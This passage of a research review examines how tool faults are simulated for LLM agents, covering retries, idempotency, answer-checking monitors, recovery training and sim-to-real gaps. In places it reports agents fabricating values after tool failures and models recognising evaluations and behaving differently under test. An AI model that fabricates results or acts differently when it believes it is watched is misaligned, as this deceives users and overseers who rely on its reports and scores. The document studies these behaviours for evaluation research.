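An idempotency key can prevent a second refund without showing the agent whether the first one went through. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested these two functions separately. Xu recorded 96 model responses proposing tool actions and replayed them through seven versions of the software around the tools, so no model ran during the trials. The faults included crashes at chosen moments, repeated delivery and lost replies. A separate log at the target system recorded what had happened. Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux.

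The full version used keys, kept a lasting record of each action, and checked the target system after a crash to see whether the action had taken place. In 200 trials with a crash after the action or a repeated delivery, it never duplicated an action, while each of three simpler versions did so in 117. Xu then removed only the check of the target system. There were still no duplicates, but in all 100 trials with a crash just after the action, the software could not determine whether the action had taken place. In the refund example, the customer would get $50 at most once, but the agent couldn't tell the manager whether the money had gone out.

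A follow-up test with lost or delayed replies showed that the harm from a retry also depends on the action. The simpler versions duplicated every new alert and every ticket update, but never a change to a case's status. The target system accepts a status change only if the case still has the expected earlier status, so it rejected the second request.

The protection slowed the system, and the full version handled about one-seventh as many operations per second as the simplest one (3.0 against 20.6 on Windows). It also did not mark an action as finished without a stored record, so when Xu made the storage fail, it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved.

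Xu lists several limitations. All the trials use the same 24 cases, so the large counts don't represent thousands of independent situations. The study covers one system on single machines, with a target built for the experiment. The simpler versions also had no recovery step, so part of their disadvantage follows from their design.

The way the software makes its keys can also cause problems. Mansoor and colleagues compute theirs from the agent, the type of action, its contents and a time window. If the shop owes a customer two separate $50 refunds in the same window, both could get the same key and the service might pay only one. If the agent itself repeats a failed call in the next window, the call gets a new key and the service will treat it as a new request.

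Some actions seem not to need a key because repeating them changes nothing. Setting a delivery address to Leeds twice has the same result as setting it once. But suppose the first request is delayed, a retry succeeds, and the customer then changes the address to York. If the delayed request now arrives, it sets the address back to Leeds. If A is the original action and B is the later one, a safe retry needs more than the first of these conditions:

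A; A = A (repeating A changes nothing)

A; B; A = A; B (repeating A after B changes nothing)

*Checking Retry Transparency in Agent Tools* (Li, 2026) found this problem in real MCP tools. One file-writing tool is labelled as safe to call repeatedly. Li paused a write of "AO", let a retry finish, and then wrote "B-EXPANDED". When the first write resumed, the file contained "AOEXPANDED", which matched neither write.

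In another test, the first action succeeded but its reply never arrived. Li tried three rules on nine workflows each. Blind retrying completed all nine, but three ended with the wrong result. Waiting for the missing reply completed none. A rule that went ahead only when a late request could do no damage completed six, all correctly. A benchmark that counted only completed workflows would rank blind retrying first. Li chose these cases to expose the mechanism, so three errors in nine is not an estimate of how often such errors happen.

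### Rate limits and the load from retries

Simple simulations also tend to leave out the effect of retries on the service. A rate limit caps how many requests a client may send in a given period, so a retry that comes too soon fails again. *Consistent LLM Call Handling* therefore requires the software to wait as long as the provider asks, or to give up if that is too long. A simulator can't test this if the fault clears on the next call regardless of the delay, as it does in AgentCheck, because waiting a minute then scores no better than retrying at once.

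Retries add traffic just when a service may be struggling, which is why EffGen lengthens its waits between them. If an overloaded orders service fails every request and each client retries three times, the service receives four requests per job instead of one. Retries can also multiply between layers. If the software makes three attempts for each call and the agent makes the call three times, the service receives nine requests. Some of these retries may be hard to spot. *Consistent LLM Call Handling* notes that operators cannot see retries that appear only in the server's log.

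Mazumder and Lia, Mansoor and colleagues, and Babu and Agrawal all set their faults or fault probabilities in advance, so their simulated services do not become less reliable when an agent sends more requests. Their scores therefore leave out any harm that retries would cause to the service and its other users.

### What controlled comparisons can establish

Researchers can reasonably reply that experiments like Wang's are meant to identify which mechanism works on which failure, not to estimate how often each failure occurs in production. Some of the conclusions don't depend on the fault profile. Retries clear brief faults that come with an error message, but they do little for stale data that looks normal. Idempotency keys prevent duplicates if the service honours them, and checks work when the information they read is up to date.

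An overall ranking of mitigations depends on the profile, so researchers should report results by fault type and persistence, as they should for rankings of agents. Mazumder and Lia already report results by fault type, as do Babu and Agrawal, but neither study compares the same fault at different levels of persistence.

To fill that gap, they could run the same tasks with faults that clear after one retry, after several, or never, and report the point at which the ranking changes, such as the 53% in the illustration. They could also count duplicate actions and extra calls as well as successes, and include some calls that time out after taking effect. A useful first test in AgentCheck would be to deny permission on every retry and count how many of the ten cases the agent still passes.

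## Comparing prompts, monitors and training

Retries can't help the refund agent with a shortened list unless it first detects that the list may be incomplete. Researchers have tried to make agents better at detecting such faults by changing their instructions, adding monitors that check their work, and training models on examples of faults. Each approach has worked in at least one test. However, the people who design a mitigation usually also choose the faults used to test it, and their knowledge of those faults can influence the design.

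### Instructions to be careful

Three studies tested a short addition to the prompt, with different results.

| Study | Added instruction | The model's task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | The tool can be wrong, so verify its output | Answer one arithmetic problem, given a broken calculator's reply | GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 46% to 81% |
| Kraishan | After each call, check whether the result is what you expected | Notice a wrong value during a multi-step task | Detection of quiet faults went from 60.6% to 59.6% |
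| Kaynar and colleagues | Report unavailable data, and never make up a value that no tool returned | Finish a multi-step task and give an answer | Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7%, but went from 38% to 40% on partial data |

The arithmetic test from 2024 is the easiest of the three. Unlike the refund agent, a model that doubts the calculator can work out the answer to 9 × (20 + 7) itself. It also has only one result to check. Even here, the disclaimer did little for models that already handled the broken calculator well. With step-by-step reasoning, it raised GPT-4's score from 86% to 89% and Gemini 1.5's from 93% to 95%.

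Kraishan suggests that a general instruction to check may be less effective when agents have to spot a wrong value while following a plan over several turns, as they did in this test. The test covered only two Claude models, with at most 96 quiet-fault runs for each prompt, so it could easily have missed a change of several points. Still, *Outcome Monitors* gives similar evidence from ToolMaze. ToolMaze's standard instructions already told agents to inspect unexpected tool outputs, yet agents with no further help completed only 10.9% of tasks with quiet faults.

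The honesty prompt helped most when the tool returned an explicit error. Fabrication fell from 15% to 6% after a denied permission and from 13% to 7% when a tool required a login. Correct answers barely changed (45.6% to 44.9%), so the prompt mostly turned fabrications into honest failures. An explicit error makes it clear that the figure is missing, and the prompt covers that case. But an agent that receives half a list can mistake it for the full one and report $4,600 while still obeying the instruction, because every amount came from a tool.

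### How RetryRealistic's monitor works

Kaynar and colleagues also built a monitor for their RetryRealistic sandbox. Once an error has appeared, one part of the monitor uses a language model to review the run after every step, along with counts of repeated and consecutive errors. The model looks for patterns such as endless retries or giving up too early, and can send the agent up to five corrections per run.

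The other part checks the final answer. In an early version, a language model simply judged whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 rejected wrong answers and 39 rejected correct ones. The final version therefore leaves most of the work to code, in four stages:

1. *Grounding.* Code extracts the main values from the answer and vetoes it if none of them appears in any tool output.
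2. *Restating.* If the answer contains no value to check, the agent has to state its result again.
3. *Recomputing.* If the task asks for a sum, average or count, code recalculates it from the rows the agent retrieved and vetoes an answer that differs. This happens before any grounding veto, because a correct total may not appear in any tool's output.
4. *Drift.* A language model checks whether the answer addresses a different question from the one in the task.

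After a veto, the agent can revise its answer once. The table compares the monitor with the honesty prompt on runs with injected faults. The fourth column shows a version without the drift check.

| Outcome | No mitigation | Honesty prompt | Monitor without drift check | Full monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45.6% | 44.9% | 54.7% | 56.3% |
| Fabricated | 17.3% | 13.7% | 13.4% | 10.8% |
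| Honest failure | 37.1% | 41.4% | 31.9% | 33.0% |
| Fabricated, partial data only | 38.3% | 40% | 40.7% | 32.1% |

The honesty prompt reduced fabrication about as much as the monitor without the drift check, and needed no extra calls. The monitor had a clearer advantage in correct answers, which rose by about 10 points. Kaynar and colleagues attribute the difference between the last two columns to the drift check, which suggests that both versions kept the step-by-step supervisor. If so, the results don't separate the supervisor's contribution to the gain from that of the checks on the final answer.

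### Why half a list passes the checks

When the orders tool returns 100 rows, no error appears, so the supervisor never starts. The agent adds up the rows and answers $4,600. Code recalculates from the same 100 rows and gets the same total. The answer also contains a value the code can trace to tool outputs and addresses the manager's question, so it passes every stage.

Suppose R is the set of refunds in the shop's records, R′ is the set the agent received, and ŷ is its answer. The recomputing stage tests the first of these equations, but the answer is correct only if the second holds:

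ŷ = Σ (amounts in R′)

ŷ = Σ (amounts in R)

The two are equivalent only when the agent has received everything that affects the total. In RetryRealistic, the full monitor did not act in 224 of the 324 runs assigned a partial-data fault.

Even the small improvement on partial data is uncertain. A fall from 38.3% to 32.1% is about 20 fewer fabrications in 324 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the reduction would be about −1 to 14 percentage points.

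To catch the missing rows, a monitor needs information from outside the list, such as a row count or a separately stored total. *Outcome Monitors* partly addresses this need. Its software uses clean runs of other tasks to learn rules that normal results follow, such as that a price is always positive or that two fields always have the same relationship. In the retail tests, it checks whether the net payment on an order equals the total for its items. When a result breaks a rule, the software leaves the result unchanged and adds a note that identifies the problem and lists other tools the agent could use.

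Across four models on 80 ToolMaze workflows, these notes raised completion from 10.9% to 28.1%. A follow-up test on other workflows removed the list of tools from the notes but kept the warning. Agents then did no better than with no note, and restoring the list raised completion by 11.4 points. This may also help explain why warnings in prompts achieve so little, since an agent that suspects its refund list is incomplete still has to work out where to find the rest.

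### Training on recoveries

In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) used examples to teach models to recover from tool failures. They took runs from ToolBench, cut each one off at its first failure, and had GPT-5 write a recovery. They then fine-tuned four open models on about 50,000 runs, 80% of which contained recoveries. When a trained agent meets an error, it also looks up the most similar of about 55 stored examples and follows the recovery action listed there.

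Vuddanti and colleagues report that recovery rose from 23.75% to 89.86%, although their results table gives 89.68% for the same model, Gemma-3-12B. The faults in the main test come from the same seven classes of tool-use error as the training faults. The researchers also built a second test with errors missing from the stored examples, but a new error message can still belong to one of those classes. The recovery rates they give for this second test match those in the main table for all four models, so it's unclear whether they are separate measurements. They also claim that agents keep 95.2% of their recovery performance on unseen APIs, but that result concerns new tools more than new faults.

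Other results in the paper suggest that the stored recovery actions account for much of the gain. Without the lookup, the trained Gemma model recovered from 61.4% of faults. An untrained Gemma agent recovered from 76.3% when a second copy of the model, acting as a critic, chose from a prepared set of recovery actions. An agent could therefore get most of the improvement without training if it had a list of suitable responses and some extra model calls.

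GPT-5 also simulated the tools and graded the runs, using guidelines that listed the expected recovery strategies. Since GPT-5 had written the recoveries used for training, a trained model may have scored well partly by responding in the way the grading favoured. Chen and colleagues add that PALADIN does not control whether a test scenario can be solved.

### Training on other kinds of disturbance

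*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) did keep some kinds of fault out of training. The benchmark has 22 kinds of disturbance. Sixteen alter the text the model sees, through typos, duplicate tools or misleading tool descriptions. The other six are runtime faults, such as a timeout or a rate limit, which replace the reply to the model's first tool call. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model on the sixteen text disturbances, then tested it on all 22.

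The comparison model had the same starting point and training code but learned from undisturbed examples. The table gives the accuracy of both models and of their shared starting model before this training. The middle column is the first column minus the gap reported for runtime faults.

| Model | Accuracy on clean tasks | Accuracy with runtime faults | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 60.8% | 37.1% | 23.7 points |
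| Trained on clean examples | 63.8% | 32.3% | 31.5 points |
| Trained on disturbed examples | 64.3% | 41.2% | 23.1 points |

Zhou and colleagues emphasize that the gap shrank by about 27%, from 31.5 points with clean training to 23.1, without any runtime faults in training. This is a fair comparison of the two training sets, but the gap was 23.7 points before training. Much of the apparent gain therefore comes from avoiding the widening that clean training caused. Accuracy under runtime faults rose by only about 4 points compared with the original model.

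The scoring also rewards persistence equally after a refused login and after a brief timeout. After the injected error, the model gets one more turn, and it earns full credit if it calls the correct tool properly. Training cut runtime-fault failures with no further call from 380 to about 240, while failures from wrong calls rose from 428 to about 462. The researchers describe this as a more persistent retry policy.

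Another experiment shows that training helps more when it includes the kind of disturbance used in the test. Accuracy on tasks with misleading tool descriptions was 18.8% after clean training and 23.0% after training on typos and duplicate tools. A training set of the same size that also included misleading descriptions raised accuracy to 30.3%. So about 4 of the 11.5 points gained did not require training on misleading descriptions.

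A fair test of training also has to separate the effect of practising recovery from the effect of practising the tasks. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a study of agents that operate computer applications, compared training on recoveries with training on successful runs of the same workflows. On one measure of error handling, the original model scored 19.9%. Training on successful runs raised the score to 23.6%, while training on recoveries raised it to 35.2%. This is good evidence that the recoveries taught the model something the successful runs did not.

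Adding too many faults during training can hurt learning. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which tools randomly returned unavailability errors while a 3-billion-parameter model was learning. Mild failure rates had little effect on the model's final success, but a 10% rate made learning slower and less stable.

### When a mitigation contains the test's assumptions

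Knowledge of the test can leak into a prompt or monitor as well as into training data. The instructions for RetryRealistic's monitor include advice on recovering from each kind of fault, and this advice closely fits the benchmark's persistence rules.

| Fault | What happens on a retry in RetryRealistic | The monitor's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout, network error, locked database | Works half the time | Retry once or twice, then switch or report |
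| Permission denied, login required | Always fails | Don't retry; find another source or report |
| Not found | Always fails | Look for the correct name |
| Malformed or partial data | Returns damaged data again | Retry once, then treat the data as unavailable |

The advice to find another source also suits a benchmark in which every task has one. The same rules could do worse elsewhere. In MCP-Injector, almost every fault that fired was permanent, so retrying a timeout would usually waste a call. A real login error may clear if the software renews an expired access token, so the advice not to retry could be wrong.

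This match doesn't prove that Kaynar and colleagues tailored the monitor to their benchmark. Vuddanti and colleagues compiled similar advice from developer forums, technical documentation and engineering blogs, such as retrying after a timeout but not after a refused permission, so a competent engineer could have written most of the monitor's rules without seeing RetryRealistic. But the experiment includes only cases where those rules are right, so it can't measure how much harm they do when they are wrong.

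A prompt that hints at the fault doesn't always help, either. Sun and colleagues tested a checklist that asked about the sign, magnitude and digits of the calculator's answer, the same features they had corrupted. When reasoning step by step, GPT-3.5 scored 80% with the checklist and 81% with the plain disclaimer, while Command-R+ scored 76% and 84%.

A detector built from fixed rules can score perfectly when the injected faults match what its rules check. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a detector for runs in which an agent extracts data from product datasheets without following the proper steps. The researchers created faulty runs by withholding the tools whose use the rules check. The detector caught all 32 completed faulty runs by GPT-5.1 and all 21 by Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers acknowledge that this perfect score follows from the design and doesn't extend to silent failures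 in general.

The software in *Outcome Monitors* flagged 79.6% of quiet faults in a set of ToolMaze workflows. Detection fell to about 46% in another test, for which someone who hadn't seen the software's rules wrote eight types of fault from a published list of production incidents. The software caught 25 of 30 faults that broke a rule on structured values, such as a number outside its usual range, but only 6 of 27 that corrupted plausible text. The monitor's notes did not raise task completion, though the new faults also left less room for improvement because agents already completed about two-thirds of the tasks without the monitor.

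### A stronger model and more calls

RetryRealistic's monitor runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is stronger than any of the four agents it supervises. It adds an average of 6.4 model calls per run, compared with the agent's 11 steps. Correct answers rose by about 20 points for each of the two Llama agents and 6 for DeepSeek-V4, but fell by 5.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The weaker agents had more room to improve with any mitigation, but they would also gain most from a better model's advice. Kaynar and colleagues don't report how well Sonnet does as the refund agent, which a shop with access to it would want to know.

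Extra computation could produce some of the improvement too. Equal limits on recovery attempts, which Babu and Agrawal used, address only part of this. Their own cost formula shows what else can differ:

K = αM + βU + γV + δR

M, U, V and R are the numbers of model calls, tool calls, verification calls and recovery actions, and the Greek letters are the compute each one uses. Two methods with the same number of attempts can make different numbers of model and verification calls, so an equal-compute comparison would hold K constant.

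More computation doesn't always help with quiet faults. In *Outcome Monitors*, two DeepSeek models completed 27 of 160 runs whether or not they used extended reasoning. Notes from the monitor raised this to 50 runs without extended reasoning and 55 with it. In a separate comparison, the notes increased completion by 15 percentage points and costs by 7%. A language-model reviewer increased completion by 3.75 percentage points and costs by 498%, though it was adapted from a published method and the original might do better.

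### Controls that separate the causes

Researchers could find out why RetryRealistic's monitor works by running the same tasks and faults with a few more versions of the monitor. Each row of the table isolates one possible cause.

| Version to test | Compare it with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone, with as many extra calls as the monitor uses | Agent alone | More computation |
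| Monitor using the agent's own model | Agent alone, with the same extra calls | Separate checking |
| Monitor using Sonnet | Monitor using the agent's own model | A stronger model |
| Monitor with its recovery advice | Monitor without the advice | The recovery rules |

The researchers could then repeat the whole set with faults written by someone who hasn't seen the monitor or the training data. They should vary how long the faults last as well as their type, for example by making some timeouts permanent and letting some login errors clear. Such changes can matter. When Chen and colleagues relaxed the limits on random faults, the benefit of their training and notes shrank by 8 points.

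Monitors also need to be tested on clean runs, which have no injected faults, because they can reject good answers. Kaynar and colleagues report no clean runs for their monitor, although it checks every final answer whether or not a tool has failed. In *Outcome Monitors*, agents completed 74 of 114 clean runs both with and without the monitor. The totals were equal because the monitor fixed five runs that failed without it and made five others fail.

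Whether false alarms outweigh the benefit depends on how common faults are. If a share π of tasks has a fault, the monitor gains G points on those tasks and changes the success rate on clean tasks by C points, the overall effect is positive when:

πG + (1 − π)C > 0

With the measured values in *Outcome Monitors* (G = 17.2, C = 0), the monitor helps at any fault rate above zero. With the least favourable ends of the 95% intervals (G = 11.25, C = −5.26), it helps only if at least 32% of tasks have a fault. A shop whose orders tool rarely fails would need a much more precise estimate of the harm on clean tasks to know whether the monitor helps.

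Finally, researchers should pair each run that uses a mitigation with a run of the same task and fault without it, and publish an interval for the difference. In *Outcome Monitors*, 62 paired runs succeeded only with the monitor and 7 only without it. The average gain was 17.2 points, with an interval from 11.25 to 23.44 that allows for the four models sharing the same workflows. Kaynar and colleagues used the same grid of tasks, faults and models with and without their monitor, so they could make a similar calculation from their existing runs.

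## What a simulated score says about deployment

Suppose the shop has tested its refund agent with injected faults and chosen a monitor that helps. The manager will want to know how many refund totals will be wrong in daily use. A benchmark score alone isn't enough to predict that number, but it can support more modest claims.

### Three claims that need different evidence

The most modest claim is that the agent has a particular weakness, and a handful of runs can establish it. If the agent reports $9,400 in clean runs but $4,600 whenever a simulated tool returns half the list, it can clearly make this mistake. The mistake matters in service only if the shop's real orders tool can also return half a list, which an old incident report might confirm. Researchers also need to identify the weakness correctly. In the false-success tests by He and colleagues, for example, most of the misled agents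 had failed to look for contrary evidence in time, rather than ignoring it. Passing a fault-injection test supports a much weaker conclusion than failing one, because the agent may still mishandle a fault that nobody injected.

A claim that one agent handles a fault better than another requires both to face the same tasks, tools and faults in a simulator that favours neither. If the simulator's errors raise both scores equally, the difference between the scores can still be right. But a simulator in which every fault clears on the next call favours an agent that retries over one that looks for another tool.

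Wang first found the benefits of safer tool interfaces using fixed programs in place of agents. The key safety results then held on an SQLite database and with three language models. Letting an agent resume interrupted work helped all three models consistently, but the benefit of verifying results depended strongly on the model. A team using a fourth model can therefore be more confident that resumable work will help than that verification will.

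The most demanding claim to draw from a simulated score is that the deployed agent will fail at a given rate. A fault-injection benchmark estimates the chance that a task fails once a fault has occurred. Predicting the deployed failure rate also requires knowing how often the real services produce faults, which the benchmark doesn't measure because the experimenter sets its fault rate.

### From a score to a failure rate

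A simple formula combines the two:

extra failures = [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] · q

As before, p is the chance that a call meets a fault and n is the number of calls per task, so the part in square brackets is the share of tasks that meet at least one fault. The new term, q, is the share of affected tasks that fail because of the fault. A benchmark can estimate q, but p and n must come from the shop's own records.

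Suppose a task takes 10 calls and 40% of tasks affected by a fault fail as a result. If 2% of calls meet a fault, 18.3% of tasks are affected and about 7.3% of all tasks fail because of faults. If only 0.2% of calls meet a fault, about 0.8% do. The benchmark score is the same in both cases. Even a large error in that score matters less than this uncertainty about the fault rate. At the 2% rate, increasing the share of affected tasks that fail from 30% to 50% only increases failures from faults from 5.5% to 9.1% of all tasks.

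q must also exclude tasks that would have failed without the faults. If the agent fails 40% of tasks with faults and 15% of the same tasks in clean runs, q is 25%. A 2% fault rate then adds 4.6 percentage points to the task failure rate, rather than the 7.3 points given by using 40% as q.

The formula depends on three assumptions:

- Faults are independent, so one failed call doesn't make the next failure more likely.
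- The shop's tasks resemble the benchmark's in their number of calls, their mix of faults and the ways around them.
- A task that meets several faults is no more likely to fail than a task that meets one.

The table shows what happens to the estimate when one of these changes.

| Conditions | Extra failures if 2% of calls fail | Extra failures if 0.2% of calls fail |
|---|---|---|
| All three assumptions hold | 7.3% | 0.8% |
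| Each fault separately has a 40% chance of ruining the task | 7.7% | 0.8% |
| Tasks take 20 calls instead of 10 | 13.3% | 1.6% |
| Backup tools share the fault, so 80% of affected tasks fail | 14.6% | 1.6% |
| All faults come from long outages that stop every tool | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The number of faults per task hardly matters at these rates, because few tasks have more than one. It would matter much more in a benchmark where 40% of calls fail.

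The mix of faults can greatly affect how many tasks fail. When faults are rare, the formula is close to n · Σ p_f · q_f, where p_f and q_f are the fault rate and failure share for each type of fault. Suppose 1% of calls time out and 10% of the affected tasks fail, while 0.1% of calls return half a list and 90% of the affected tasks fail. Over 10 calls, timeouts add about 1.0 percentage points to the task failure rate, and half lists, a quiet fault that is ten times rarer, add about 0.9.

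### Outages that several tools share

The orders and payments tools may depend on the same database, network or login service. If so, they can fail together, which affects the estimate in two ways.

A single outage can stop both a tool and the agent's backup for it. In a benchmark that breaks the orders tool but leaves the payments tool working, 40% of affected tasks might fail. The failure rate could be far higher if the same outage stopped both tools. Iannillo and colleagues applied each fault they drew to all of a task's tools, so their results may be a better guide to a shared outage than to the loss of one tool.

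Failures also come in clusters. Suppose the shop runs 1,000 tasks a day and all the tools are down together for one full day in fifty. In the records, 2% of calls fail, as in the first example. On 49 days no task fails because of a fault, and on the fiftieth all 1,000 do. That averages 20 failed tasks a day, well below the 73 that the formula predicts for independent faults. The manager may still prefer 73 scattered failures a day, which staff could correct each day, to a day with no refund totals.

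A better estimate treats shared outages separately:

extra failures = o · q_o + (1 − o) · [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] · q

Here o is the share of tasks that fall within a shared outage, and q_o is the share of those that fail because of it. If 0.5% of tasks fall within an outage and all of them fail, and the other tasks face the 0.2% fault rate, the total is about 1.3%. To use this formula, the shop needs more than a single average error rate. It needs records of when each fault began and ended and which tools it affected.

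### Why error logs are a poor substitute for fault rates

Published error rates differ widely. *RecSys Factory* (2026) describes a platform on which agents help to run recommender systems. Over 78 days, it made 1,624 tool calls for two main developer accounts, and 78.6% succeeded. About 83 of the unsuccessful calls meant only that some data wasn't ready yet. Excluding them, the error rate was about 16.3%. In *EmailBench* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 1,170 calls (0.3%) returned an API failure. If each task took 10 calls and 40% of the tasks affected by an error failed as a result, these rates would cause about 33% and 1.3% of tasks to fail.

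Neither rate is a good value for p, because error logs include mistakes by the agent. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment-banking work, error rates ranged from 2.3% of calls for GPT-5.4 to 12% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the tools alone caused the errors, the models' rates should have been much closer. Rates also varied by tool type, from 0.3% for file operations to 11.0% for terminal commands, which the models write themselves.

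Error logs also miss faults that produce no error message. The software in *EmailBench* truncated tool results at 8,000 characters, and the analysis did not count a list as failed just because it was truncated. That was reasonable for measuring API errors, but a refund agent could add up a truncated list and get the wrong total.

An error rate also doesn't show how many errors do damage. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), agents worked almost entirely through the API of ServiceNow, a business software platform. Successful and failed tasks had similar rates of API errors, which suggests that agents usually recovered from them. It would probably exaggerate the harm to assume that 40% of the tasks with an API error would fail because of it.

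### Matched trials in a smart home

Some researchers have tested directly whether success in simulation carries over to the real world. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, ran the same smart-home commands in a simulator and in a real home with a camera watching the lights. They measured how often the simulator approved something that then failed:

false clearance risk = P(real trial fails | simulated trial passes)

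The simulator passed all 240 trials with a single light. The result in the home depended on what the researchers checked.

| What the researchers checked in the home | Failures in 240 trials |
|---|---|
| The command's report that it had finished | 240 |
| The light's state according to the home's software | 20 |
| The light's visible state, as the camera recorded it | 42 |
| The outcome after everything had settled | 0 |

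The 42 failures on camera occurred only while a light was switching off, at checks up to a quarter of a second after the command. The trials in the table followed a fixed plan. When an agent chose the actions in another 32 trials, the camera recorded 12 failures, and again none remained once the light had settled.

Software tools can have the same problem. A payments tool may report that it has issued a refund a moment before the month's total includes it. An agent that reads the total immediately gets the old figure, but a simulator that updates every record at once would never reproduce this delay. In other respects, the study differs greatly from the refund agent's case. Zhan and colleagues injected no tool faults, and we can learn little about how an agent handles half a list from a light that is slow to switch off.

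The failure rates didn't carry over to other buildings either. The reports of completion, the software's recorded state and the settled outcome were right in all 120 trials in an office and all 80 in a second home, though the cameras there couldn't measure very brief failures. The software at both sites waits for a device to confirm a change before reporting it. A failure rate from another company may therefore not apply to a shop, even if the two use similar tools.

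Adding a second simulator didn't help. Its results matched the first simulator's in every case that both could evaluate, and both passed trials that failed in the home. Measurements from the home were more useful. Zhan and colleagues used earlier failures to predict the risk in a new setup, in which a door sensor switched on a lamp. In all eleven test sessions, their predictions beat a baseline that ignored which property was being checked. But in seven of the last eight sessions, which had controlled lighting, a simple lookup of each device's past delays beat their predictions.

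### Simulated customers and real ones

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks, and ran the same tasks with 31 language models in that role. The agent (GPT-5.2) and the scoring stayed the same. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people as customers. It completed more with most general-purpose models as customers, up to 77.8%.

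Simulated customers were easier to deal with than real people. They gave more details at the start, stayed polite and rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. Four models trained specifically for such roles gave lower success rates than people did, but the researchers attributed this to trouble following the instructions.

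Part of the difference between the models and people is ordinary variation between people. When the researchers compared success rates at each level of task difficulty, the models in their main table differed from people by an average of 10 to 22 percentage points, while separate groups of people differed from each other by about 8 points.

The automatic scores also differed from the participants' judgments, so any forecast of a failure rate depends on who decides what counts as failure. Participants considered 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures to be successful, and 33% of those it passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful.

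A fixed correction may not remove the error. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) also compared real and simulated customers on τ-bench. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), which discusses that study, reports that the agent's success varied by up to 9 points depending on the simulator. Testing with simulated customers underestimated the agent's performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

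These studies simulate people, while the tools work normally. They show that simulating people can shift an agent's score by more than 10 points, but not how much simulating a tool would change the agent's recovery from a fault. Tests of simulated tools, such as those Wang and colleagues ran for MCP-Persona, haven't shown this either.

### A "sim-to-real gap" measured within simulation

AgentRobustBench appears to offer the missing comparison, because Zhou and colleagues, a different team from the one that studied simulated customers, report a "sim-to-real gap" for 21 models. However, they calculate it by subtracting accuracy on disturbed tasks from accuracy on clean ones, and both come from the benchmark. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, a research agenda that shares two authors with AgentRobustBench, define the gap differently:

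G(π) = ψ_s(π) − ψ_r(π)

Here π is the agent, ψ_s is its score in simulation, and ψ_r is its score on the same measure in the real environment. AgentRobustBench has no real-environment score ψ_r.

Runtime faults lowered accuracy in AgentRobustBench by roughly 30 points on average, but the injector broke the first call in every faulted run. If 2% of first calls failed in deployment and nothing else changed, accuracy would fall by about 0.6 points. Zhou and colleagues linked every disturbance to a reported software problem or a published study, which is evidence that such problems occur but doesn't show how often.

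### Forecasts checked against production

No published study appears to compare agents' scores under injected faults with the same agents' incidents in production. The closest work, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), forecasts other kinds of failure. In a test at OpenAI, the researchers took conversations from an earlier model's users, removed identifying details, and had a new model write the next reply. A language model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After the new model's release, the researchers measured the same behaviours in real conversations.

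Across 60 forecasts for three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When some behaviours are far more common than others, forecasts can correlate this well and still be several times too high or too low. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 for a behaviour that occurred 35.2 times per 100,000, about 21 times as often. Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, but they did better for behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

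The largest errors came mainly from differences between the test environment and production, not from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Fault-injection benchmarks may have the same problem, since their environments are often much less realistic. However, the forecasts cover how often a model misbehaves, not how often it recovers from a broken tool.

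Models may also recognize artificial tools as a test and act differently. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as real use or evaluations. Across groups of conventional evaluations, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied largely on obvious cues in the format, such as exam-style questions. In 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from alignment tests, models stated that they were being evaluated, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Graders judged that this awareness affected decisions more often in those tests than in simulated deployments. A refund agent might notice that every timeout has the same wording or that the customers have placeholder names. It could then check results more carefully than it would in deployment, which would make its score too high. This evidence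 comes from other kinds of evaluation, so it doesn't establish that agents behave this way in fault-injection benchmarks.

### Replaying incidents

A shop can start to relate simulated scores to deployment by replaying its own incidents. If its orders tool once returned only 100 of 200 rows, an engineer can save that reply and replay it to the current agent. Mazumder and Lia designed AgentCheck for this kind of testing.

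A replayed incident keeps the fault's real wording and size. However, the shop can replay only incidents that somebody noticed, so faults that are hard to notice will probably be scarce among the replays. The saved replies may also contain customers' names and payments, which the shop must remove or protect.

The agent may also make calls that the recording doesn't cover. Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model simulate the tools for coding agents, using about 120,000 sessions by OpenAI employees. The simulator had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool calls and read-only versions of network services. The original session also helped it reproduce brief outages, which the researchers consider important because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour.

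With all of this information, another model picked the simulated session as the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart. Without the extra information, the figure was 11.6%. This test shows that the sessions look real, but a convincing reply can still contain the wrong refund total.

### Staging tests and paired trials

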